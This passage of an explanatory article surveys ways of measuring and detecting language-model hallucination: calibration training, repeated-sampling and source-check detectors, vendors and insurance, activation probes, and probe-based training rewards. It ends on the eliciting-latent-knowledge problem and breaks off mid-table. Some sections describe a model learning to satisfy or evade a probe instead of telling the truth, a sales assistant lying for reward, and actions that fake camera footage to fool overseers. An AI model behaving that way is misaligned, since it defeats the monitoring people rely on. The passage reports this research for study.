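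The reward for "I don't know" depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. Starting from the assumption that every success rate is equally likely, the method calculates the probability *Q* that the model would be right less than half the time if it answered:

reward for abstaining = 0.5 × (2*Q* − 1)

Suppose that, of eight attempts, one is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. *Q* is then about 94%, and each abstention gets a reward of 0.44. If five are right and one is wrong, again with two abstentions, *Q* is about 6% and each abstention gets −0.44. TruthRL, the earlier method with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, gives an abstention 0 in both cases.

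The team trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on three question sets. On average, 69% of the Llama model's answers were right, compared with 65% with TruthRL. The Qwen model averaged 65%, compared with 60% with TruthRL. Removing the confidence penalty lowered the team's averages by only about one percentage point. Training reduced ECE by 30.8% on average, but ECE still ranged from 0.13 to 0.35.

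That fall may owe more to abstention than to better confidence, because ECE covers only the questions a model answers. The published scores for Llama on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, imply these results per 100 questions:

| Llama 3 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told to abstain when unsure, no training | 27 | 37 | 36 |
| TruthRL | 34 | 19 | 47 |
| CalibraRL | 27 | 12 | 61 |

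CalibraRL removed two-thirds of the original model's wrong answers and almost none of its right ones. If many of those wrong answers were confident, ECE would have fallen even if the remaining probabilities hadn't changed. CalibraRL gave about 7 fewer right answers and 7 fewer wrong ones than TruthRL, which suits a buyer only if avoiding a wrong answer matters more to them than getting a right one.

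### Self-knowledge or habit

A model could give calibrated numbers without examining its own state, for example by learning to give lower numbers to questions that look obscure. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn from text how people sound when they are sure, but not how often those people are right. The small models that reported near-certainty 90% of the time fit this view well.

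Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from a sense of how hard questions are. They took two models of the same size, pretrained on different data, and trained each to predict whether it would get a trivia question right. On average, each model gave itself a 46% to 48% chance of being right on the questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only the other got right. A model that judged only general difficulty should have shown no such gap, so the models had some self-knowledge, but the gap was only about six percentage points.

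Newer work looks inside the models. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a representation of confidence forms while the model is answering, before the prompt asks for a rating, and that the model retrieves it later when it states a number. This representation explains much of the variation in stated confidence that word probabilities do not, so the number reflects more than how fluently the model produced the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that such confidence also affects what models do. Neither finding settles whether this is introspection in a stronger sense, a question the first paper explicitly leaves open.

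The two explanations are compatible. A model can have useful information about whether its answer is right and still habitually say "95%", and RLCR's results look as if training weakened that habit. But the Brier term rewards any stated confidence that predicts whether the answer will be marked correct, even if the model bases it on superficial features of the question rather than on an assessment of its answer. And if the answer key repeats a popular misconception, a model that gives the correct answer learns to state low confidence in it.

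### Sending doubtful answers to a person

For a buyer the origin of the number matters less than whether it predicts errors. OpenAI lists human review among the precautions for high-stakes uses of GPT-4, and confidence can decide which answers get it. If a review costs *C*, an error that reaches a customer costs *L*, and reviewers catch every error, a review pays when:

(1 − *q*) × *L* > *C*

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $30, the company should review any answer that is less than 83% likely to be right. In the ten-answer example, the five answers with 60% stated confidence go to a person, who finds three of the four errors by checking half the work. The five with 90% stated confidence go straight to customers. But only 80% of those are right, so the expected loss on each is $6, and the company should have reviewed them too.

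A company with a fixed number of reviewers only needs answers ranked by confidence, so reviewers can start with the least confident and check as many as they have time for. Calibration matters when the company has to decide how many reviewers to hire. Companies can also use confidence scores to route hard questions to a more expensive model, which Wang and colleagues tested along with withholding doubtful answers. Companies whose model gives unreliable scores can buy a separate trust score.

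A company can use its own records to correct a model's inflated confidence, replacing "90%" with the share of answers marked 90% that turned out right. The correction may stop working when customers start asking about something new, as the rise in the RLCR model's ECE from 0.03 to 0.21 suggests. A company that reviews only the doubtful answers won't notice this failure, so it also needs to check a random sample of the confident ones.

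## Checking answers from outside the model, and the companies that sell it

A company that rents a model from its developer usually can't retrain it to output a confidence level, and may not be able to see its word probabilities, but it can still check the model's answers. It can ask the same question again and look for disagreement, compare the answer with a document, or use a second model to evaluate it. Several start-ups built products on these methods, and insurers are now deciding which of the remaining errors to cover.

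### Asking the same question again

A model tends to repeat a fact it saw many times in training, whereas details it invents tend to change from one attempt to the next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this difference to detect invented details. The model writes an answer, then 20 more answers to the same prompt with more randomness. A language model then checks whether each extra answer supports each sentence in the first answer. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. If a sentence giving someone's birthplace gets 3 "yes" results and 17 "no" results, it scores 0.85, and the birthplace is probably invented.

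The researchers tested this on 238 biographies written by GPT-3, after people had checked all 1,908 sentences. About 73% of the sentences contained an error, so a detector that flagged sentences at random would be right 73% of the time. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, about 93% of SelfCheckGPT's flags were right, compared with 88% for the best method based on GPT-3's word probabilities. Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3, which makes detection harder.

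The method also takes a lot of computation. Checking a typical eight-sentence biography took 20 extra answers, and comparing each sentence with each answer took 160 comparisons. A small classifier can do the comparisons almost as well as a large model, and using 4 extra answers instead of 20 only slightly weakened the match with human ratings.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Their method samples ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The spread across the groups is the semantic entropy:

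SE = −Σ P(*c*) ln P(*c*)

P(*c*) is the probability that an answer has meaning *c*, and the sum runs over all the groups. If the developer hides the model's probabilities, P(*c*) is the share of the ten answers that fall in that group, which works about as well.

One question in the paper is what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is the mutant protein KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D.

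| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- |
| All G12C (right) | 0 |
| 7 G12C, 3 G12D | −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61 |
| 5 of each | 0.69 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |
| All G12D (wrong) | 0 |

A product can withhold any answer whose entropy is above a chosen threshold. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, where chance gives 0.5. Entropy calculated from exact wording scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70. The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly. For example, when one model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted the two dates as disagreement.

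### Comparing the answer with a source

Companies that supply their own documents can check answers against them. HHEM, the classifier behind Vectara's leaderboard, scores how likely an answer is to be consistent with a source, from 0 to 1. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) gives the example of the source "I am in the United States" and the answer "I am in California". HHEM scores this 0.3, because the answer could be true but the source doesn't establish it.

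Lynx, from the start-up Patronus AI, is a version of the open model Llama 3 with extra training on answers that people had marked as right or wrong. It reads the question, document and answer, writes out its reasoning, and returns a pass or fail. A company can run a similar check without special training by asking any capable model to rate the answer from 1 to 5, a method called LLM-as-a-judge.

Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model combines a model's assessment of an answer, the answer's agreement with other sampled answers, and word probabilities into one trust score. Galileo sold a wider package of more than twenty measures, including hallucination detection and adherence to the supplied documents, according to Techzine's *Cisco strengthens AI observability by acquiring Galileo*.

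Longer jobs are harder to check because a model may summarise documents, then summarise its summaries, and introduce an error at any stage. Microsoft's *VeriTrail* checks whether the intermediate steps support a claim, which helps a developer find where an unsupported one entered.

Source checks test whether an answer is faithful to a document, so they would pass "8 bar" from the out-of-date pump manual. But they can catch a lie that contradicts the document, such as the sales assistant's claim that its phone is waterproof.

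### How many of the flags are right

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 10% of the correct ones. It flags 40 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, so only about 30% of the 135 flagged answers are actually wrong. The other 865 answers pass, and 10 of them are wrong. The error rate among answers that reach customers without review falls from 5% to 1.2%, but reviewers spend most of their time on correct answers.

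The same detector becomes less useful as the model improves. The last column assumes that a review costs $5, an error that reaches a customer costs $30, and reviewers correct every error they see.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Errors that pass | Net saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 240 | 67% | 40 | $3,600 |
| 50 | 135 | 30% | 10 | $525 |
| 10 | 107 | 7% | 2 | −$295 |

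At these prices the detector pays for itself only if more than about 2.4% of the answers are wrong. If an error costs $3,000, the threshold falls to about 0.02%. So as error rates fall, a law firm could still want a detector after a shop's help desk has stopped needing one.

SelfCheckGPT did badly in a real case of this kind. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested it on RAGTruth, a set of answers that models wrote from supplied web passages. It caught 94% of the hallucinated answers, but only 21% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. The published figures imply that about 18% of all the answers were hallucinated and that SelfCheckGPT flagged about 80% of them. Flagging every answer would have done almost as well. The test used only three extra answers per question, not twenty, which may have hurt SelfCheckGPT's performance.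 A plain LLM judge caught 86% of the hallucinated answers, and 48% of its flags were right.

### Independent tests and vendors' own

Chen and colleagues work at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, not at one of the specialist vendors. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

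The detector in the example with 50 errors has an F1 of 0.43. The table shows three of the detectors the team tested. A model produced the errors in HaluEval on request, while those in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, the team's own dataset, arose naturally.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| LLM judge, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
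| Small model trained on labelled examples | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

A vendor that tests its product on planted errors can therefore report an almost perfect score for a detector that misses many real ones. The small trained model missed less than 1% of the errors in HaluEval, but 30% of those in RAGTruth and 23% of those in TRIVIA+. Long documents also make detection harder. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.62 when the source was longer than 5,000 characters, or two to three pages.

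A judge's score also depends on who labels the test answers. A judge with three worked examples in its prompt scored 0.69 against human labels and 0.93 against labels from a language model. Individual human annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so the team had to combine several votes on each answer. The language models in these tests are old, so newer judges may do better.

The Amazon study included none of the four companies' products. Sardana's comparison covered three of them and found Cleanlab's trust score at or near the top on all six of its datasets. But this is effectively the vendor's own test, since the code is in Cleanlab's repository and Plushcap's *Cleanlab Blog*, an index of the company's posts, includes the comparison. Sardana left Lynx out of four datasets because Patronus had trained it on them, which was fair but left only two for comparing it. A plain LLM judge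 tied for the lead on both finance datasets, so it was hard to beat in both studies.

Vectara has published evidence against its own detector, HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a newer method, FaithJudge, which shows an LLM judge examples of hallucinations that people had marked in other summaries of the same article. Compared with the ranking from human annotations, FaithJudge put 6 pairs of models in the wrong order, while the HHEM leaderboard put 16 in the wrong order. FaithJudge needs human annotations for each article, so a customer can't simply use it on new documents.

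Other academic work gives more reason for caution. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found that most measures for detecting hallucinations agreed poorly with each other and with human judgements, and that one had scored well on some data by labelling almost everything as hallucinated. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a detector looked promising when researchers marked each answer by counting the words it shared with a reference answer, but its results did not hold up consistently when they used a marking method closer to human judgement.

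A buyer can run its own test of a checker, but needs a lot of labelled answers. If 5% of answers are wrong, a sample of 200 contains about ten errors. A checker that catches eight of them could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

### Errors that the checks miss

Repeated sampling can't catch an error that the model makes every time, as the last row of the sotorasib table shows. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is meant for arbitrary errors, not for misconceptions learned in training or lies told to earn a reward. The dishonest sales assistant would pass this check because it says "yes, it's waterproof" on every attempt.

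Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly this affects existing detectors. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the model's wrong main answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, about as good as guessing or worse. This follows almost directly from the definition, because semantic entropy detects errors by how much the sampled answers vary in meaning, and these don't vary. Methods that use word probabilities or ask the model whether it was right also did worse on these errors.

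Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated samples, but about as many, or slightly more, self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. If that pattern continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

A different model may help catch self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools answers from several models before calculating the entropy. If one model answers G12D ten times and another answers G12C ten times, each model's entropy is zero, but the pooled entropy is 0.69. The disagreement shows that the answer needs checking, but not which model is right.

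Models used to judge another model's answers can share its blind spots, and they tend to favour answers from their own model family. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which compares three commercial document-search products, measured this bias and corrected it by taking a majority vote among judges from different families. But a vote doesn't help when all the judges learned the same misconception or rely on the same incorrect document.

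### Who still sells detectors

Two of the four vendors now belong to larger companies. Handshake, which runs a hiring platform for graduates and sells human-labelled data to AI developers, bought Cleanlab in January 2026. *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others* (Temkin, 2026) reports that Handshake mainly wanted Cleanlab's staff. The staff will now work on improving training data, according to *Handshake Acquires Cleanlab To Build Data Quality And Evaluation Capabilities* (Chowdhry, 2026).

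Cisco bought Galileo for an undisclosed sum (TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability*). Splunk, a Cisco company, now sells the product as Splunk Agent Observability, which checks an AI system's output and also tracks its behaviour, usage and cost.

Patronus remains independent but has moved into a different business. In June 2026 it raised $50 million to build simulated environments for training and testing AI agents, bringing its total funding to $70 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI grabs $50M in funding to stress-test AI agents* (2026). Lynx is still available to download from Patronus AI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

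Vectara comes closest to still selling what it started with, although it now packages detection with an agent platform (Vectara's *How we fine-tuned Mockingbird V3 MM for semiconductor AI agents*). It also sells a Hallucination Corrector. By Vectara's own figures, the corrector reduced hallucination rates to about 0.9% in initial tests (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and to under 1% for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters (Vectara press release).

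Four companies are a small sample, but their histories suggest that hallucination detection sells better as part of a larger product than by itself. Given the test results, one plausible reason is that a specialist can't charge much for a detector if customers can get similar accuracy by prompting a model they already pay for. A detector also saves customers less as models become more reliable, as in the base-rate example. There may still be demand, since Cisco evidently thought its customers would want these checks, but investors seem to expect more growth in testing agents' actions than in checking chatbots' answers.

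### Insuring the errors that get through

A company can also try to pass the cost of the remaining errors to an insurer. Most older policies didn't mention AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy might still cover a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology errors-and-omissions policy might cover liability for faulty software. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that claims could end up in dispute if the policy doesn't mention AI.

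American insurers now have standard wording for refusing these claims. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes policy forms that many of them use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. The definition would include any chatbot, since it covers any system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

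Insurers don't have to use the exclusions. An executive at Verisk, the office's parent company, said that insurers with enough expertise might keep covering AI (National Mortgage News, *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*). But more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, according to a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026) reports that by November, AI exclusions were also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies.

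The type of policy matters because different errors cause different kinds of loss. Personal and advertising injury usually includes defamation, so the new exclusion could affect an American company facing a claim like the Munich publisher's. Air Canada's wrong advice about a refund caused a purely financial loss, which general liability insurance doesn't normally cover. A company worried about such errors needs errors-and-omissions cover, so exclusions in those policies would hurt it more.

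In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions. It may be unclear, for example, whether a claim "arises out of" AI if a model drafted an advertisement and an employee then rewrote half of it.

Specialist insurers, including Testudo, Armilla and Vouch, sell cover for generative AI. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, describes a policy from Chaucer and other underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers hallucinations, inaccurate outputs, model drift (a decline in a model's performance over time), data leaks and defamation. How much a company could recover would depend on the limits and conditions in the policy itself, which the site only summarizes.

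To set a price, an insurer needs an estimate of the expected loss:

expected loss = answers × error rate × chance that an error leads to a claim × average claim

If a model gives a million answers a year and 1% are wrong, it makes 10,000 errors. If one error in 1,000 leads to a claim and the average claim is $5,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. If one error in 100 leads to a claim, the expected loss is $500,000. Hallucination tests can help estimate the error rate, but insurers can learn how many errors lead to claims only from experience, and they have little of it. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear.

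The lack of data may explain why insurers are, according to the risk specialist Erin Kenneally, excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) notes that Kenneally's new company aims to supply the evidence underwriters need, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

Even if a model performs well on average, insurers would still be exposed to many claims at once. Insurance works best when losses are mostly independent, but thousands of customers may use the same model. If it gives all of them the same wrong answer, they could all claim together, and repeated sampling would not have revealed the error.

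A performance guarantee would go further than an advertised error rate, because the vendor would pay when its product fell short. The closest example seems to be a plan by Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026. Harbor wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions, and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). If all $10 million went to claims, Harbor could pay 2,000 of them at $5,000 each.

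## Detecting hallucination from a model's internal activity

Repeated sampling uses only the model's answers, so it misses an error that the model makes every time. Anyone who can run the model on their own computers can also read the numbers it computes while it writes. These numbers often differ between true and false statements, so a small program can be trained to tell the two apart. This takes far less computation than sampling ten answers. Some researchers also hope to use these numbers to learn what a model believes, which a fact-check can't show.

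### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token (word fragment) as a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and predicts something about the text, such as whether a statement is false.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built one as follows:

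1. They collected 6,084 short true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a wrong entry from a table, so that hydrogen's atomic number became 34 instead of 1.
2. They fed each sentence to a model and recorded the 4,096 activations of one layer at the last word.
3. They trained a classifier to predict "true" or "false" from these numbers, using five of the six topics.
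4. They tested it on the sixth topic, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about that topic.

Their classifier was a small neural network, but many later probes use a simpler, linear formula:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ turns the total, including *b*, into a number between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the statement is false, training adjusts *w* and *b* to bring *p* close to 1 for false statements and close to 0 for true ones. For example, if the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.8, −0.4 and 1, and *b* is −1.5, then the total is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, and *p* is 0.73. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a statement's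 activations lie along that direction.

Using the best layer of Llama 2 7B, Azaria and Mitchell's probe correctly classified 83% of sentences as true or false on topics left out of its training. Accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. With an older model, OPT-6.7B, the probe's accuracy was 71%. Asking OPT-6.7B directly, with a few worked examples, gave about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of classifier also reached only 54% when it used text representations from BERT, a much smaller model, so the wording of the sentences provided little information about whether they were true.

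The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. It got 64% right at best, or 71% after the researchers used some of those sentences to choose a better cut-off. GPT-4, a stronger model than OPT, got 84% right when the researchers asked it about the same sentences.

### Finding a truth direction without labels

A probe trained this way needs facts that people have already labelled. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels in an earlier paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and used the fact that exactly one must be true.

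Let *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ be the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" statements. Training reduces this quantity, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by giving 50% to everything, so the second term requires one of the two to be near zero. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25. The researchers also subtracted the "Yes" statements' average activations from each "Yes" statement's activations, and did the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe couldn't just detect which word came last.

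The method answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly. A probe trained with labels got 83.7%. In another test, starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the model's answers got worse while the information inside it stayed intact. This is encouraging for detecting dishonesty, but it rests mainly on one model, because most of the models tested ignored the bad examples.

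The method also cannot ensure that the direction it finds represents truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that another prominent difference between the paired statements may satisfy the loss just as well.

### Reading the activity at the right word

These probes read the last word of a statement, but a chatbot's answer usually continues after the important fact. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that the signal is strongest at the words that state the answer. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best word to probe is "Hartford".

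The table shows AUROC for Mistral 7B, where 0.5 is chance. Winobias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide who a pronoun refers to.

| Method | Trivia | Winobias | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest word score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
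| Probe at the last word written | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The third row is useful in practice because it doesn't require the model to answer first. A product could read the model's activity at the end of the question and search for documents if the model seems likely to answer incorrectly. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also studies detection before the model starts to answer.

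Probes trained on one kind of task often fail on another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes usually did better than chance, but rarely better than the model's own word probabilities unless the two tasks needed similar skills, as two kinds of factual recall do. A company that trains a probe on trivia therefore can't assume it will work on contracts. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) similarly argues that models' internal representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

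In one of the paper's experiments, the model wrote 30 answers to each question and the probe picked the one most likely to be right. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of trivia questions, mostly ones where the model did not consistently favor the right answer. On these questions, the model's internal activity distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even though the model usually wrote a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training to predict likely words may override whatever in the model tracks the truth. That would be a fault in how the model turns information into text, and need not involve an attempt to mislead.

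It is less clear whether probes can catch the errors that repeated sampling misses. Probes could predict fairly well from a single answer whether the model would give many different answers if asked again (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90 across four models). They were much worse at predicting whether the model would keep repeating the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

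Law firms and hospitals need to check long answers that are mostly right but contain a few errors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing.

The researchers asked models for detailed answers on thousands of topics, including landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each name, date or citation as supported or not. The probe scores every token with the linear formula above, and each name or date gets the highest score among its tokens. This helps because only part of a name or date may be wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002".

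The researchers also tried a stronger version, which trains the probe together with small additions to the model called LoRA adapters. This improves detection but can change what the model writes, so they added a penalty to keep the output close to the original model's. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. "Caught" is the share of invented items the detector flags when it also wrongly flags 10% of real ones.

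| Detector | General questions, AUROC | Caught | Medical questions, AUROC | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

Suppose a memo contains 100 names, dates and citations, ten of them invented. The best detector would flag about seven of the invented ones and wrongly flag about nine of the 90 real ones. This would save a lawyer some time, but the detector would still miss about three fakes.

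The labels contain errors too, which limits how well any probe can score. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test, the labelling system caught 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probes also target invented items rather than false connections between real ones, so they may miss a real court case cited for something it didn't decide.

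Obeso and colleagues tried stopping the model and substituting "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Meaningfully reducing hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they concluded the method was not yet reliable enough for a product.

Newer work suggests that more elaborate probes won't help much. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that almost all of the signal in three models lay along one direction, the difference between the average activations for hallucinated and correct examples. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance. A simple linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complicated designs. They used carefully paired examples, so a product would probably score lower. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026)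 applies similar probes to models that have been compressed to use less memory.

A probe can also work on text from another model. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe on one model to check another model's answers, its AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on the first model's own answers. *Grounding Probes* (October 2026) also uses a separate "observer" model, which reads an answer while the probe reads the observer's activations. A company that rents a closed model could therefore still use a probe to check its answers.

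A probe that uses one model's activity to detect hallucinations in another model's text is useful to buyers, but less useful for detecting lies, because the observing model's activity can't directly show what the writing model believed. If a probe works almost as well on other models' text as on its own model's, much of what it detects is probably how the text looks to a well-informed reader, rather than anything private to the model that wrote it.

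### How a familiar name can trigger a hallucination

A probe can detect a warning in a model's activity, but it can't show why the model answered anyway. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey found part of the explanation by tracing the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts.

One group of features, active by default when a user asks a question, leads the model to reply that it can't answer. Another group becomes active when the question contains a familiar name, and suppresses the first. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar-name features suppressed the default ones and the model answered "basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, the default features stayed active and the model declined to answer. They then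 switched on the familiar-name features artificially, and the model replied that Batkin played chess.

The same thing can happen without interference when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. The name was apparently familiar enough to switch off "can't answer", so the model guessed a title. This may also explain why models in the HalluHard test abstained more often on invented papers than on obscure real ones.

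Obeso and colleagues note that changing such features changes whether the model answers, so the features affect abstention rather than merely correlate with it. But they indicate whether a name is familiar, not whether a statement is true. On this account, the model invents a paper because the mechanism that controls whether it answers has failed, which can happen without the model believing that the title is wrong.

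### Using probes as training rewards

A developer can also use a probe to train the model. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response, and checking a long answer by web search is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for reading and changing models' internal activity. Their method trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own mistakes:

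1. The model writes a long answer. One probe finds the factual claims in it, and a second estimates how likely each claim is to be a hallucination.
2. When a claim looks doubtful, the model must choose whether to keep, retract or correct it, and write the retraction or correction.
3. Another probe estimates the chance that the new text fixes the problem. There is one such probe for retractions and one for corrections.
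4. Training makes high-scoring retractions and corrections more likely. A separate check that the text is readable and on topic also affects the score.

The team trained all the probes to imitate the judgements of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Using the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 to have Gemini judge every response.

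The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which seemed to make it more careful in the rest of the answer. The last 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system wrote 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to pick one. Without the extra training, the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by roughly 31%.

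The monitor caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those and properly retracted another 36%, so it corrected or retracted about a third of its hallucinations overall. It made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

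The main worry about this method is that the model might learn to satisfy the probe instead of telling the truth. It could find wordings that score well without being correct, or change its internal activity so that the probe no longer detects its errors. Prasad and colleagues guarded against the second problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the new model's text, and training can't alter the copy's activations.

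A frozen copy doesn't prevent misleading wordings, but the evidence suggests they weren't a serious problem here. Gemini's checks of claims on the web also showed that hallucinations had fallen, and the reward probes identified good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original model's. But Gemini had supplied the labels for the probes, so the probes and the final test could share its mistakes. The researchers also checked samples by hand. They accept that the model might learn to evade the probes with longer training.

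Even if the training works, it has a drawback for safety research, because a probe used to train a model is no longer an independent check on it. Prasad and colleagues kept the two monitoring probes out of the reward, which preserves some independence. A company that only wants its customers to find fewer mistakes has little reason to take this precaution.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

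AI safety researchers were considering a related problem before most of this research began. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a program that uses those predictions to choose actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine when it isn't. The model may represent the tampering even though a person watching the footage can't see it. The problem is how to train the model to report it.

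An obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an extra part that answers questions about what is happening, on cases where people know the answer. Suppose the cameras guard a painting:

| Situation | What the model knows | What a viewer concludes | Reporter A | Reporter B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Painting there, camera working | There | There | "There" | "There" |
| Painting stolen, camera working | Gone | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
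| Painting stolen, thief has faked the footage | Gone | There | "Gone" | "There" |

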